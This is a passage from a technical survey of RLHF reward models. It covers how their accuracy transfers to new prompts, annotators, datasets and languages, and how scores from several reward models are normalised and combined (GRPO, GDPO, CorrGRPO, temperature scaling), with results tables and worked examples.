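Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, tested the effects of new prompts and new responses separately. They trained reward models on 51,200 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from 17 language models, and used an existing reward model in place of human judges. They tested the models on held-out prompts from the same dataset, on responses from four other language models to the training prompts, and on responses from those four models to the held-out prompts. They mostly reported Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. The table converts τ to the share ranked correctly, assuming no ties.

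| Reward model | Familiar prompts and response sources | New prompts | New response sources | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

The drop was less than a point on new prompts and about 4 to 6 points on responses from new language models. However, the new prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the two sets were much more alike than a household question and a red-teaming conversation. Some of the drop on new responses may have occurred because they were harder to rank. The original 17 language models ranged from GPT-4 to weak early open models, whereas the four new ones were all small open models, so their responses may have been closer in quality.

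Even so, the result matters for policy training, because as a policy changes, its responses become less like those the reward model was trained on. A reward model that does well on held-out prompts can still lose accuracy on the responses it scores late in training.

### New annotators

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports a test of how well reward models transfer to new annotators. The researchers split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' judgements and tested them on the fifth's, rotating the groups and using three random seeds. Accuracy was 69.6 percent on the held-out group and 72.4 percent on the groups in the training set.

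OpenAI's reward models lost 2.8 points of accuracy on held-out annotators, about an eighth of their advantage over guessing. Their accuracy could not have been much higher, since annotators agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time. But the held-out annotators were not very different from the rest. OpenAI had hired a single team of about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selected them with a screening test and given them the same instructions. Some of the loss may also have come from the prompts, if the groups judged different ones.

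OpenAI also hired annotators who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the original annotators did. This suggests that the policy's advantage extends to new annotators, though they came from the same two companies as the original ones.

Few tests keep the prompts and responses fixed and use annotators from a different population. The loss can be far larger when annotators' standards conflict, as it was for the simulated minority in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment.

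The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) varies the stated preference rather than the people. It starts with four responses in different styles, and a language model writes a user request to suit each one. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", one request asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop. A reward model must therefore rank the same responses differently depending on the request. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, from the family that led RewardBench 2, averaged 70.0 out of 100.

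A developer could describe an annotator pool's standard in the prompt, so that it is no longer hidden context. One reward model trained on the combined data could then serve several pools. The *RMGAP* scores suggest that current reward models don't yet follow such descriptions reliably, even when the preference is only about style.

### Moving between datasets

Most evidence on transfer comes from testing a reward model on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, which usually changes the prompts, responses and annotators together. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026), Le, Cao and colleagues did this with three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. They trained on one dataset and tested on the others in the same category, without any training on the target data.

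They were mainly interested in weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the training data for a larger one. This setup imitates a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. For comparison, they also trained 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen reward models on each dataset's original labels, which they call gold labels. The tables give the Llama models' accuracy.

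| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic helpfulness | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | **72.6%** | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | **79.3%** | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | **77.3%** |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic harmlessness | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic harmlessness | **72.5%** | 92.6% | 90.2% |
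| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | **96.5%** | **91.1%** |

Across both model families, models trained on another dataset's gold labels scored an average of 5.22 points below those trained on the target dataset's own labels. Calculated from the published accuracies, the mean loss was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness, and individual results ranged from a loss of 13.9 points to a gain of 7.3.

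All the gains are on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, where models trained on either of the other harmlessness datasets beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF lost 8 to 10 points on other test sets. The dataset seems to be an easy test and a poor source of training data, so the small average loss for harmlessness is weak evidence that harmlessness transfers well in general.

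Le and colleagues say that their design can't separate the effects of prompts, responses and labelling rules, because all three differ between datasets. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (word fragments) and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. The labelling procedures also differ. Anthropic's workers picked one of two replies, several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings. A model trained on HelpSteer3 may do badly on Anthropic's data because it misjudges short replies, which a developer would want to fix, or because it correctly applies a standard that Anthropic's workers did not share, which a developer would not necessarily want to fix.

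### New languages

Translation is a cleaner test because it changes the wording but keeps the labels. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda et al., 2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages and compared reward models' accuracy on the translations with their accuracy in English. Models that output a score lost more than 8 percent on average, and the worst lost more than 13 percent. Generative reward models, which are language models asked to state a verdict, lost 3 percent on average.

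Reward models lost more accuracy on some types of translated prompts than on others. One 8-billion-parameter model lost 20.8 points on ordinary chat but only 3.4 on safety. Its overall accuracy ranged from 79.8 percent in Spanish to 64.0 percent in Hebrew. Across the ten best models, accuracy fell least on reasoning prompts on average. Some of the loss came from poor translation, since better translations raised accuracy.

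A reward model trained on English comparisons can outperform one trained in the target language. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version. On translated tests, the English-trained models beat those trained in the target language by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average, depending on the language and the base model. The main exception was Chinese chat, where English training did worse by 14.0 points with one base model and 11.1 with the other.

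Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage of training in English to the base model's internal states, which already represent many languages well. Training in English changed those states least, while training in Korean made the states for different languages most alike. Translation errors in the training data may also have made the other models worse. Neither study tested new annotators. The translated data kept the original judges' labels, and Korean speakers might prefer different responses.

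### Staying close to the pretrained model

If training on one dataset damages general features of the pretrained model, limiting the damage should help. Le and colleagues propose a method called ANCHOR, which keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises the reward model's internal states for moving away from it. For each response the penalty is

$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t - h_t^{0}\big\|^2$$

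where $h_t$ is the reward model's final-layer state at token $t$ of the response, $h_t^0$ is the frozen copy's, $T$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the number of values in each state. Training minimises the usual preference loss plus a small multiple of this penalty for both responses. It took 14 percent longer in a typical run, and scoring costs nothing extra because the developer discards the frozen copy after training.

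With ordinary training on the small model's labels, the larger models averaged 6.37 points below a model trained on the target's gold labels. ANCHOR reduced the gap to 5.45. Training on the source's gold labels without ANCHOR left a gap of 5.22, so ANCHOR removed most of the loss from weak labels but not the loss from changing datasets. The researchers applied it only to weak labels, so it might help a reward model trained on human judgements more or less than this.

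ANCHOR also failed on some pairs of datasets. When the Qwen model moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's helpfulness data, its accuracy was 56.8 percent with ANCHOR and 59.4 percent without it. The small model that supplied the labels also scored 59.4 percent. Changing the layer or the penalty strength did not fix this. Preserving general features can't help much if the two datasets reward different things.

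### Making two kinds of text look alike

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) also uses unlabelled text from the target. Its method, DIAL, adds a second output to the reward model, called a critic, which learns to distinguish source text from target text. The shared network learns to produce internal states that the critic cannot distinguish, while the reward output trains on the source's comparisons. If good responses from the source and the target end up with internal states that are close together, the reward output can separate good responses from bad ones in both.

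They tested DIAL on a 2-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how well a model trained on the target's own labels did.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal text to informal internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled comparisons to a full safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
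| Essay fragments to whole essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL performed as well as training on the target's labels when only the language changed. On essays, where the task also changed, it closed about a seventh of the gap. A simpler method that added a text-generation objective did slightly better there, scoring 0.562.

The theory behind DIAL shows why it can't solve the problem of new annotators. Wu and Choudhury prove that

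$$\text{error on target} \;\le\; \text{error on source} + \tfrac{1}{2}K W$$

where $W$ is the distance between the two distributions of text and $K$ limits how fast the score can change as the text changes. The proof assumes that one true reward function applies to both. If one pool prefers refusals and another prefers compliance, $W$ can be zero and the reward model will still be wrong for one of them.

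The method can also match the wrong features. Suppose the source task is to pick out a vegetable among fruits, and the target task is to pick out a fruit among vegetables. The network could match fruits with vegetables and learn "not fruit", which works on the source and fails on the target.

DIAL may be more useful for handling changes in the policy's responses. In one experiment, Wu and Choudhury sampled the policy's latest responses after each round of reinforcement learning and used them as unlabelled target data, which required no new human judgements. The policy was quicker to learn when to comply and when to refuse, and it did better on held-out prompts.

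### One reward model, three sets of prompts

Accuracy tests cannot show what happens to a policy trained on unsuitable prompts. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (September 2026) give an example in *Rufus-Air*, which describes how Amazon researchers trained a 106-billion-parameter model. The final stage of training used reinforcement learning with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model that *RMGAP* also tested. The researchers kept the reward model fixed and tried several sources of prompts.

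With prompts from the full HH-RLHF data, the policy became noticeably worse at other skills, especially coding and following instructions. With HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction-following declined. The researchers concluded that the reward model could not score those prompts reliably. For the same reason, they also ruled out prompts with complex constraints or tool use.

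They ended up using 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts after removing examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses. The policy's win rate on hard prompts in the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 83.1 to 89.1 percent, and on creative writing from 38.6 to 53.0 percent. Scores on the other benchmarks they monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points.

The paper describes the failed runs without giving scores, so the size of the damage is unknown. But the pattern matters for gates and routers, because a component that scores only suitable prompts can still affect behavior on other prompts. Every update changes the same policy, so bad scores on chat prompts can make the policy worse at coding.

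### Accuracy and the size of scores

Most of these studies measure pairwise accuracy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines this in the usual way, as the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, with ties counting as half. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect accuracy, but it does affect a weighted sum of scores.

In the medicine example, the detailed answer scores 0.8 points higher than the brief one on helpfulness. Suppose the harmlessness model wrongly scores the brief answer higher. At equal weights, the detailed answer still ranks first if the harmlessness gap is 0.2, but the brief answer ranks first if the gap is 1.5, as in the example. Pairwise accuracy counts one error in both cases. A component model used off-distribution can therefore be fairly accurate and still seriously harm the combined model if its gaps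 are large when it is wrong.

Unfamiliar input does seem to change the size of scores. A reward model's score is the product of three quantities:

$$r(x,y) = \|w\|\,\|h(x,y)\|\cos\psi$$

where $h$ is the final internal state, $w$ is the list of weights in the output layer and $\psi$ is the angle between them. In their 2025 experiments, Hong and colleagues found that $\|w\|$ stayed close to 1 during training, while the length of $h$ grew and became more variable. On new prompts and responses, the lengths also fell in a different range from those on familiar ones. If the angle stays the same, a state that is 50 percent longer gives a score 50 percent larger in magnitude, whether or not anyone's preference is stronger.

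Adding a penalty on the square of each batch's average score made the lengths more consistent. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 79.4 to 80.5 percent when prompts and response sources were both new. The benefit looked larger in reinforcement learning, where true quality stopped improving halfway through training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalised one.

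The *Rufus-Air* measurements also suggest that a component's influence varies with the prompts. The reward model scored chosen responses above rejected ones by an average of 4.2 points on HH-RLHF and 6.7 on HelpSteer3. In a sum of reward models with fixed weights, it could therefore have about 60 percent more influence on HelpSteer3 prompts. Some of that difference may be justified, because the chosen and rejected responses in HelpSteer3 may differ more in quality.

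### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the effects of prompts and annotators, researchers would need several pools of annotators to judge the same responses to the same prompts, and to repeat this with several sets of prompts. Dai and colleagues did part of this by collecting helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of the same responses, but a full test would also vary the annotators and the prompt sets.

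Suppose three pools of annotators each judge the same 10,000 response pairs from each of three prompt sets: everyday requests, red-teaming and technical questions. The researchers train a reward model on each of the nine combinations of pool and prompt set, using 8,000 of its pairs, and test each model on the remaining 2,000 pairs from every combination. This gives 81 accuracies.

| Test data | Number of accuracies | What they measure |
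|---|---|---|
| Same pool, same prompt set | 9 | The baseline |
| Same pool, different prompt set | 18 | The loss from new prompts |
| Different pool, same prompt set | 18 | The loss from new annotators |
| Different pool, different prompt set | 36 | Whether the two losses add up |

The experiment would need 90,000 judgements, about as many as Anthropic initially collected. Each accuracy estimate would have a standard error of about 1 point, small enough to detect losses like those between helpfulness datasets. Some pairs should come from the starting policy and some from a policy after reinforcement learning, to measure the effect of new responses separately. Half of each pool should follow another pool's instructions, to separate the effect of who the annotators are from the effect of what they were asked. Several members of each pool should also judge the same test pairs, because disagreement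 within a pool limits how accurately a reward model can be expected to predict that pool's judgements.

The researchers should record the gaps between scores as well as their order, and compare the probabilities those gaps imply with how each annotator pool voted. They could then tell whether an unfamiliar prompt set makes a component model less accurate, makes its scores more extreme, or both.

How a developer should combine reward models would depend on the results. If most of the loss came from new prompts, the developer would have good reason to use a gate or router, or to collect each pool's judgements on a wider range of prompts. If it came from new annotators, pooling would be hiding real differences between annotators, and it would be better to keep the models separate and decide openly how much weight to give each pool. If it came from new responses, regularly collecting judgements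 of the current policy's output would probably matter more than the choice of combination rule.

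## Whether scores from different reward models can be compared

Adding, averaging or taking the minimum of scores from several reward models assumes that a point from one model is worth a fixed number of points from another. A developer can set that number with a weight, but the weight stays valid only if the scale of the scores doesn't change. That scale depends partly on how consistent the annotators were, how noisy their labels were and how long training lasted, which have little to do with how good a response is.

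### Where the size of a gap comes from

If a reward model fits its annotator pool perfectly, and a share $p$ of the pool prefers one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model sets the gap between their scores at

$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap between two responses' scores reflects how many annotators in a pool agree on which is better, not how much they care. The gap is 2.94 when 95 percent agree and 1.10 when 75 percent agree. If one pool prefers response A by 95 to 5 and another prefers response B by 75 to 25, a plain sum of the scores picks A, because it gives the first pool's preference 2.7 times as much weight.

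Large gaps also depend on very few judgements. Among 100 annotators, reducing the number of dissenters from five to one raises the gap by 1.65 points, to 4.60. Few datasets have close to 100 judgements per pair. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this with chess, where the Bradley-Terry model rates a few players from many games. Preference data has about as many responses as comparisons, so the scores are not well calibrated.

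The scale of the scores also depends on how consistent the annotators are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case in which the perceived difference in quality varies randomly around the true one, following a logistic distribution. If the true difference is $u$ and the variation has scale $s$, the share of annotators who prefer the better response is $\sigma(u/s)$, so the gap between the two responses' scores is $u/s$. Halving $s$ doubles the gap. Two pools of annotators with identical views can therefore produce scores on different scales if one pool is more consistent.

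This is desirable if both pools are trying to measure the same thing, because the more consistent pool deserves more weight. But if one pool judges helpfulness and the other harmlessness, careless work by the harmlessness annotators makes harmlessness count for less in the sum, which developers would not want.

Training length has a similar effect. The loss on a pair never quite reaches zero, however much higher the preferred response scores. Even when the network already ranks every training pair correctly, further training can keep lowering the loss just by widening the gaps between scores.

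Regularisation instead shrinks the gaps between scores. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which ranks a coding agent's attempts at a task, fits Bradley-Terry scores with a penalty on their squares. Suppose one response beats another in 19 of 20 comparisons, and the penalty is half the sum of the squared scores. The penalty reduces the gap between the two scores from 2.94 to about 2.2. With 1,900 wins in 2,000 comparisons, the same penalty reduces it only to 2.93. The size of the dataset can therefore affect the scale of the scores even when the annotators' preferences are the same.

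### Label noise and calibration

Label noise shrinks some gaps more than others. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong at random, a true agreement rate of $p$ becomes $p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$ in the data. The table shows the effect of reversing 30 percent of labels.

| True agreement | Gap without noise | Agreement in the noisy data | Gap with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 68% | 0.75 |
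| 75% | 1.10 | 60% | 0.41 |

The order stays the same, but the larger gap shrinks by 74 percent and the smaller one by 63 percent. Even a unanimous preference would produce a gap of only 0.85.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) ran this test on four public datasets, using reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, a reward model trained with 30 percent of its labels reversed kept at least 90 percent of its best accuracy. The worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, kept 79 percent. If that model's best accuracy was 65 percent, keeping 79 percent of it would mean an accuracy of about 51 percent, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

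Without added noise, some datasets produced more confident models than others from the same number of examples. As Shen and colleagues added noise, the models became much less confident, with implied probabilities gathering around 0.5. Confidence fell faster for HH-RLHF and for a set of chatbot comparisons from LMSYS than for the other two datasets. They suggest that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier to begin with. A component trained on HH-RLHF might therefore have less influence in a raw sum than one trained on cleaner data, regardless of which standard the developer prefers.

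Noise can even improve calibration, the match between the probabilities a model implies and the choices people make. Shen and colleagues found that reversing 30 percent of the labels in UltraFeedback cut calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the original model was overconfident and the noise shrank the gaps between its scores. Good calibration is therefore not evidence of good data. A model that implied 50 percent for every pair would be useless, yet it would be perfectly calibrated if the order of the responses were random.

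### Which rules depend on the zero and the unit

The comparison loss leaves the zero point of each component reward model's scores uncertain and, in practice, their unit as well. A shift in the zero point adds a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt, and a change of scale multiplies all of its scores by a positive constant.

| Combining rule | Effect of a shift | Effect of a change of scale |
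|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, compared within a prompt | None | Changes the weights |
| Minimum | Can change which component decides | Can change which component decides |
| Mean minus a penalty for spread | Changes the penalty | Changes the mean and the penalty |
| Log-sigmoid sum without a reference response | Changes each component's influence | Changes each component's influence |
| Log-sigmoid sum with a reference response | None | Changes each component's influence |
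| Sum normalised across a batch of prompts | Shrinks real differences and adds noise | Changes the weights |

The earlier example of a reward model that scores tax answers near 10 and cooking answers near −5 helps explain the last row. If its scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each topic, a batch split evenly between the two has an overall standard deviation of 7.6. Dividing by that shrinks a one-point difference between two cooking answers to 0.13. Subtracting the batch's average also leaves nearly every tax answer with a positive reward and nearly every cooking answer with a negative one. Over many responses to the same prompt, these offsets cancel out on average, but they make training noisier.

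A change of scale can affect every rule in the table, but it would not affect a rule that uses only the order of the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a method called GOPO, which replaces each score with the response's rank among the responses to the same prompt, because pairwise training makes only the order trustworthy. A drawback is that a trivial difference can move a response up as many places as a serious one.

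### Fixed statistics from a reference policy

The most direct repair is to measure each component's mean and standard deviation once and use them to put all the components on a common scale. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, did this for a medical question-answering system at Alibaba. Its rewards ranged from formatting checks that return 0 or 1 to Bradley-Terry scores with no upper limit. Before reinforcement learning began, they ran the starting policy on a set of validation prompts and recorded the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each component $k$. From then on, they used

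$$\tilde r_k = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

where the limit $\delta$, for example 5, removes extreme values.

They kept the statistics fixed because running averages change with the policy. If the policy becomes safer, the running average of safety scores rises, and a response that earned a positive safety score early in training may earn a negative one later.

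A less obvious weakness of fixed statistics is that the standard deviation across all the validation prompts includes differences between prompts that come from the free offset $C(x)$. Suppose two components each have a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt, but one also has offsets that vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 3. Its overall standard deviation is 3.2, so after normalisation it has only about a third as much influence as the other component on the choice between two responses. A developer could avoid this by measuring the spread within each prompt and averaging the results.

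After normalising the scores, Xu and colleagues still had to choose the weights. They first tried adjusting them continually so that every component contributed equally to the total reward, but this made training oscillate. Formatting improved quickly, so its weight fell, and then formatting got worse and its weight rose again. A second scheme gave more weight to components that were far below a target or that indicated low confidence, and less to components that were correlated with others. In a blind evaluation on 100 hard questions, physicians found 9 severe errors with the second scheme and 21 with equal contributions. Both schemes used normalised scores, so the difference is evidence about how to weight components, not about whether to normalise their scores.

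The discount for correlation divides a component's weight by one plus the sum of its absolute correlations with the others. Two identical safety models would together count as one, which is sensible. But using absolute values also penalises negatively correlated components. A harmlessness score with a correlation of −0.8 to helpfulness would lose as much weight as one with a correlation of 0.8, although it carries the opposite information.

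### Normalising within a group of responses

Many developers now train policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has a normalisation step built in. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt and each response $j$ receives a total reward $R_j$. GRPO converts it into an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response:

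$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

When the reward has several components, $R_j$ is usually their weighted sum. Subtracting the group's mean removes every component's offset. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the total on a standard scale but doesn't change the components' scales relative to each other. If harmlessness scores vary ten times as much as helpfulness scores, they still dominate the total.

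Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, the method that *GDPO* proposes, normalises each component before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

It then normalises the results across the whole batch so that advantages don't grow as the developer adds components. This step does no harm because the offsets are already gone.

NVIDIA researchers developed GDPO mainly to preserve differences in reward that GRPO discards, rather than to reconcile units. Suppose two responses each receive two rewards of 0 or 1. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the better response passes both tests, GRPO gives the same advantages, although the lead is twice as large. GDPO, before its batch-wide step, gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

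One of the paper's other examples is wrong. Three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Their totals are equal, so GRPO gives every response zero advantage. At equal weights GDPO does the same, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and sum to zero, although the paper states that GDPO would give non-zero advantages.

The experiments compared the methods on tool use, maths and programming. In tool use, one reward checked the format and returned 0 or 1, while the other measured correctness on a scale from −3 to 3. In maths, one reward checked the answer and the other checked that the response was no longer than 4,000 tokens. In the programming runs in the table, one reward was based on the share of tests passed, and the other was for staying within the length limit, which only correct programs could earn.

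| Task and policy size | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool use, 1.5 billion | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool use, 3 billion | Accuracy | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| AIME maths, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME maths, 1.5 billion | Over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME maths, 7 billion | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
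| AIME maths, 7 billion | Over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests programming, 7 billion | Tests passed | 63.2% | 65.8% |

A simpler fix for the two-response problem is to remove the division by the standard deviation from GRPO. This failed badly in tool use, where the policy never learned the required format.

GDPO's good results are little evidence of how it would work with reward models trained on different annotator pools, because its rewards were automatic checks, and in maths both already ran from 0 to 1. Normalisation also did not make the weights dependable. In the 7-billion-parameter maths runs, halving the weight on length barely changed how often responses exceeded the length limit, because length was much easier to learn than maths. Only cutting the weight to a quarter had a clear effect. Granting the length reward only for correct answers worked better and raised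 GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, though 12.3 percent of responses then exceeded the limit.

Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test on image generation in *Arena-T2I Hard*. They combined PickScore, a Bradley-Terry model of human taste, with a checklist of whether the image matched the prompt. They trained the same image model with a raw weighted sum and with GDPO, at equal weights, and compared the results on 1,000 new prompts. An AI judge preferred the GDPO version 51.3 percent of the time, which is within sampling error of a tie. On faithfulness to the prompt, the raw sum won by 57.2 to 42.8 percent. The faithfulness verdicts are rough, because the researchers extracted them from the judge's written reasoning by keyword and could not classify 30 to 40 percent of them. Still, GDPO seems mainly to have shifted the balance between the two aims rather than improved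 both.

They also tried normalising each checklist question separately and adding the results. This made the checklist's influence grow with the number of questions, which is about 18 for a typical prompt. This version performed worse overall than the other two. Even when every component has equal influence, a developer can increase an objective's influence by splitting it into more components.

### When normalisation reverses a ranking

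*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), an Alibaba report on an agent that carries out tasks on mobile phones, objects to GDPO because dividing each component by its own spread changes the weights and can change which response ranks higher. In an invented example of this, four responses each receive one score for completing the task and another for efficiency.

| Response | Success | Efficiency | Raw sum | Success, normalised | Efficiency, normalised | Normalised sum |
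|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | −1.00 | 1.41 | **0.41** |
| C | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 1 | 0.48 | **1.48** | 1.00 | −1.41 | −0.41 |

Response D completes the task and B does not, and the raw sum puts D ahead by 0.96. After normalisation, B leads by 0.83. The standard deviation is 0.5 for success and 0.014 for efficiency, so dividing by them multiplies the relative weight of efficiency by 35. B scores 0.04 higher on efficiency, so any factor above 25 puts it ahead. GDPO would then raise the probability of B, which failed, and lower that of D, which succeeded. Adding ranks instead of scores would also put B ahead of D.

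*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, presents much the same property as a benefit. It proves that two responses with the same weighted sum can receive different advantages when each reward is normalised separately, and argues that this preserves detail that GRPO discards. But if the developer chose the weights deliberately, two responses with the same sum are equally good by the developer's standard, and giving them different advantages overrides that choice.

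The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether the raw weights were chosen deliberately. It is strong for the phone agent because the developers decided how much efficiency should matter compared with success. Separately trained reward models have no such chosen weighting to preserve, since the relative scale of their scores is partly an accident of training.

When all the responses to a harmless question are about equally safe, a harmlessness model's scores differ mainly because of its errors. Dividing the scores by their small standard deviation gives those errors as much influence as a real difference in helpfulness. Setting a minimum for each component's standard deviation would limit this.

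Ordinary GRPO has a related problem when every response in a group succeeds. Only the efficiency reward then varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels whatever small weight the developer gave it. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* sets a minimum for the denominator in groups with a high success rate. The minimum is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate at which the system begins to reward efficiency. With $p = 0.8$, it is 0.4. If efficiency rewards within a successful group have a standard deviation of 0.02, the resulting advantages have a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 1. All the reward components share one denominator, so responses in a group keep the ranking given by their summed rewards.

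In a test on a 27-billion-parameter model, the full reward design matched ordinary reinforcement learning in training accuracy and used 32.5 percent fewer output tokens. Without the floor, responses became even shorter, but accuracy levelled off at a lower value. This supports the argument about amplifying small differences. The test did not include GDPO, so only the arithmetic supports the point about reversed rankings.

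Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, also keep the raw sum and change only the denominator. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so a component with large scores can dominate it. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91 percent of the total. They replace each covariance with the corresponding correlation, which has no units:

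$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,m}\rho_{km}}}$$

They trained code-writing models of four sizes with seven rewards and averaged the share of problems solved across four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% | **28.1%** |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | **36.4%** |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | **45.6%** |
| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | **51.5%** |

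GDPO was almost level with GRPO at three of the four sizes, a weaker result than its developers found. CorrGRPO did best throughout, but it does not make scores comparable, because a component with large scores still dominates the numerator and therefore the ranking. It changes how strongly each prompt's group affects the policy, and this effect depends on the units of the raw rewards, since multiplying them all by ten multiplies the advantages by ten.

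### Normalising by dataset

Prompts from different datasets can also produce rewards of different sizes. In *ReCal*, Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide which other language models to consult about a question. They computed advantages for each reward separately, as GDPO does, and added them. They then multiplied each group's advantages by the relative spread of its raw rewards, which partly undoes the group normalisation and gives more weight to questions on which the sampled responses differ. Finally, they normalised the advantages within each dataset by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

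The system's answers matched the reference answer an average of 48.1 percent of the time across seven question-answering datasets, compared with 41.4 percent for an earlier method, Router-R1. The gain is for the whole system, which also had a new set of rewards. The training data came from only two datasets.

Normalising by dataset would stop a component with large score gaps on one kind of prompt from dominating training. It would also give equal influence to a dataset whose responses hardly differ and one where the choice between responses matters.

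### Temperature scaling

The methods so far standardise the spread of the scores, but the resulting gaps may not match anyone's preferences. In temperature scaling, the developer collects new judgements on a set of responses and divides all of a component's scores by a single number $T$, chosen to make the implied probabilities fit those judgements as closely as possible. If a component gives gaps of 2.94 to pairs on which its annotators split 75 to 25, $T$ is about 2.7. Dividing by $T$ does not change the order of the responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step of this general kind wherever a developer uses reward scores as probabilities, for example in routing or safety gates.

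With several components, every pool should judge the same responses, each by its own standard. If only the helpfulness pool judged them, $T$ would measure how well each component predicts helpfulness. The harmlessness model does worse than chance on Anthropic's helpfulness data, so no positive temperature would make its scores fit, and the best choice would be a $T$ so large that the model had no influence.

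A single temperature corrects overconfidence caused by long training, but it can't undo the uneven compression caused by label noise. It also can't correct a component that is overconfident on some prompts and underconfident on others. It would not separate standards that pooled training had already merged, although it might restore some of the lost calibration.

After temperature scaling, a one-point lead implies the same level of agreement within each component's pool. This is the best case for comparing scores directly, but the scores still measure only agreement, not the importance of what is being judged. For example, one pool might judge whether advice about drug doses is dangerous, while another judges whether an answer uses British spelling consistently. If 95 percent agree in both pools, the two verdicts get equal score gaps, and an unweighted sum lets consistent spelling offset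 a dangerous dose.

### Equal influence and equal worth

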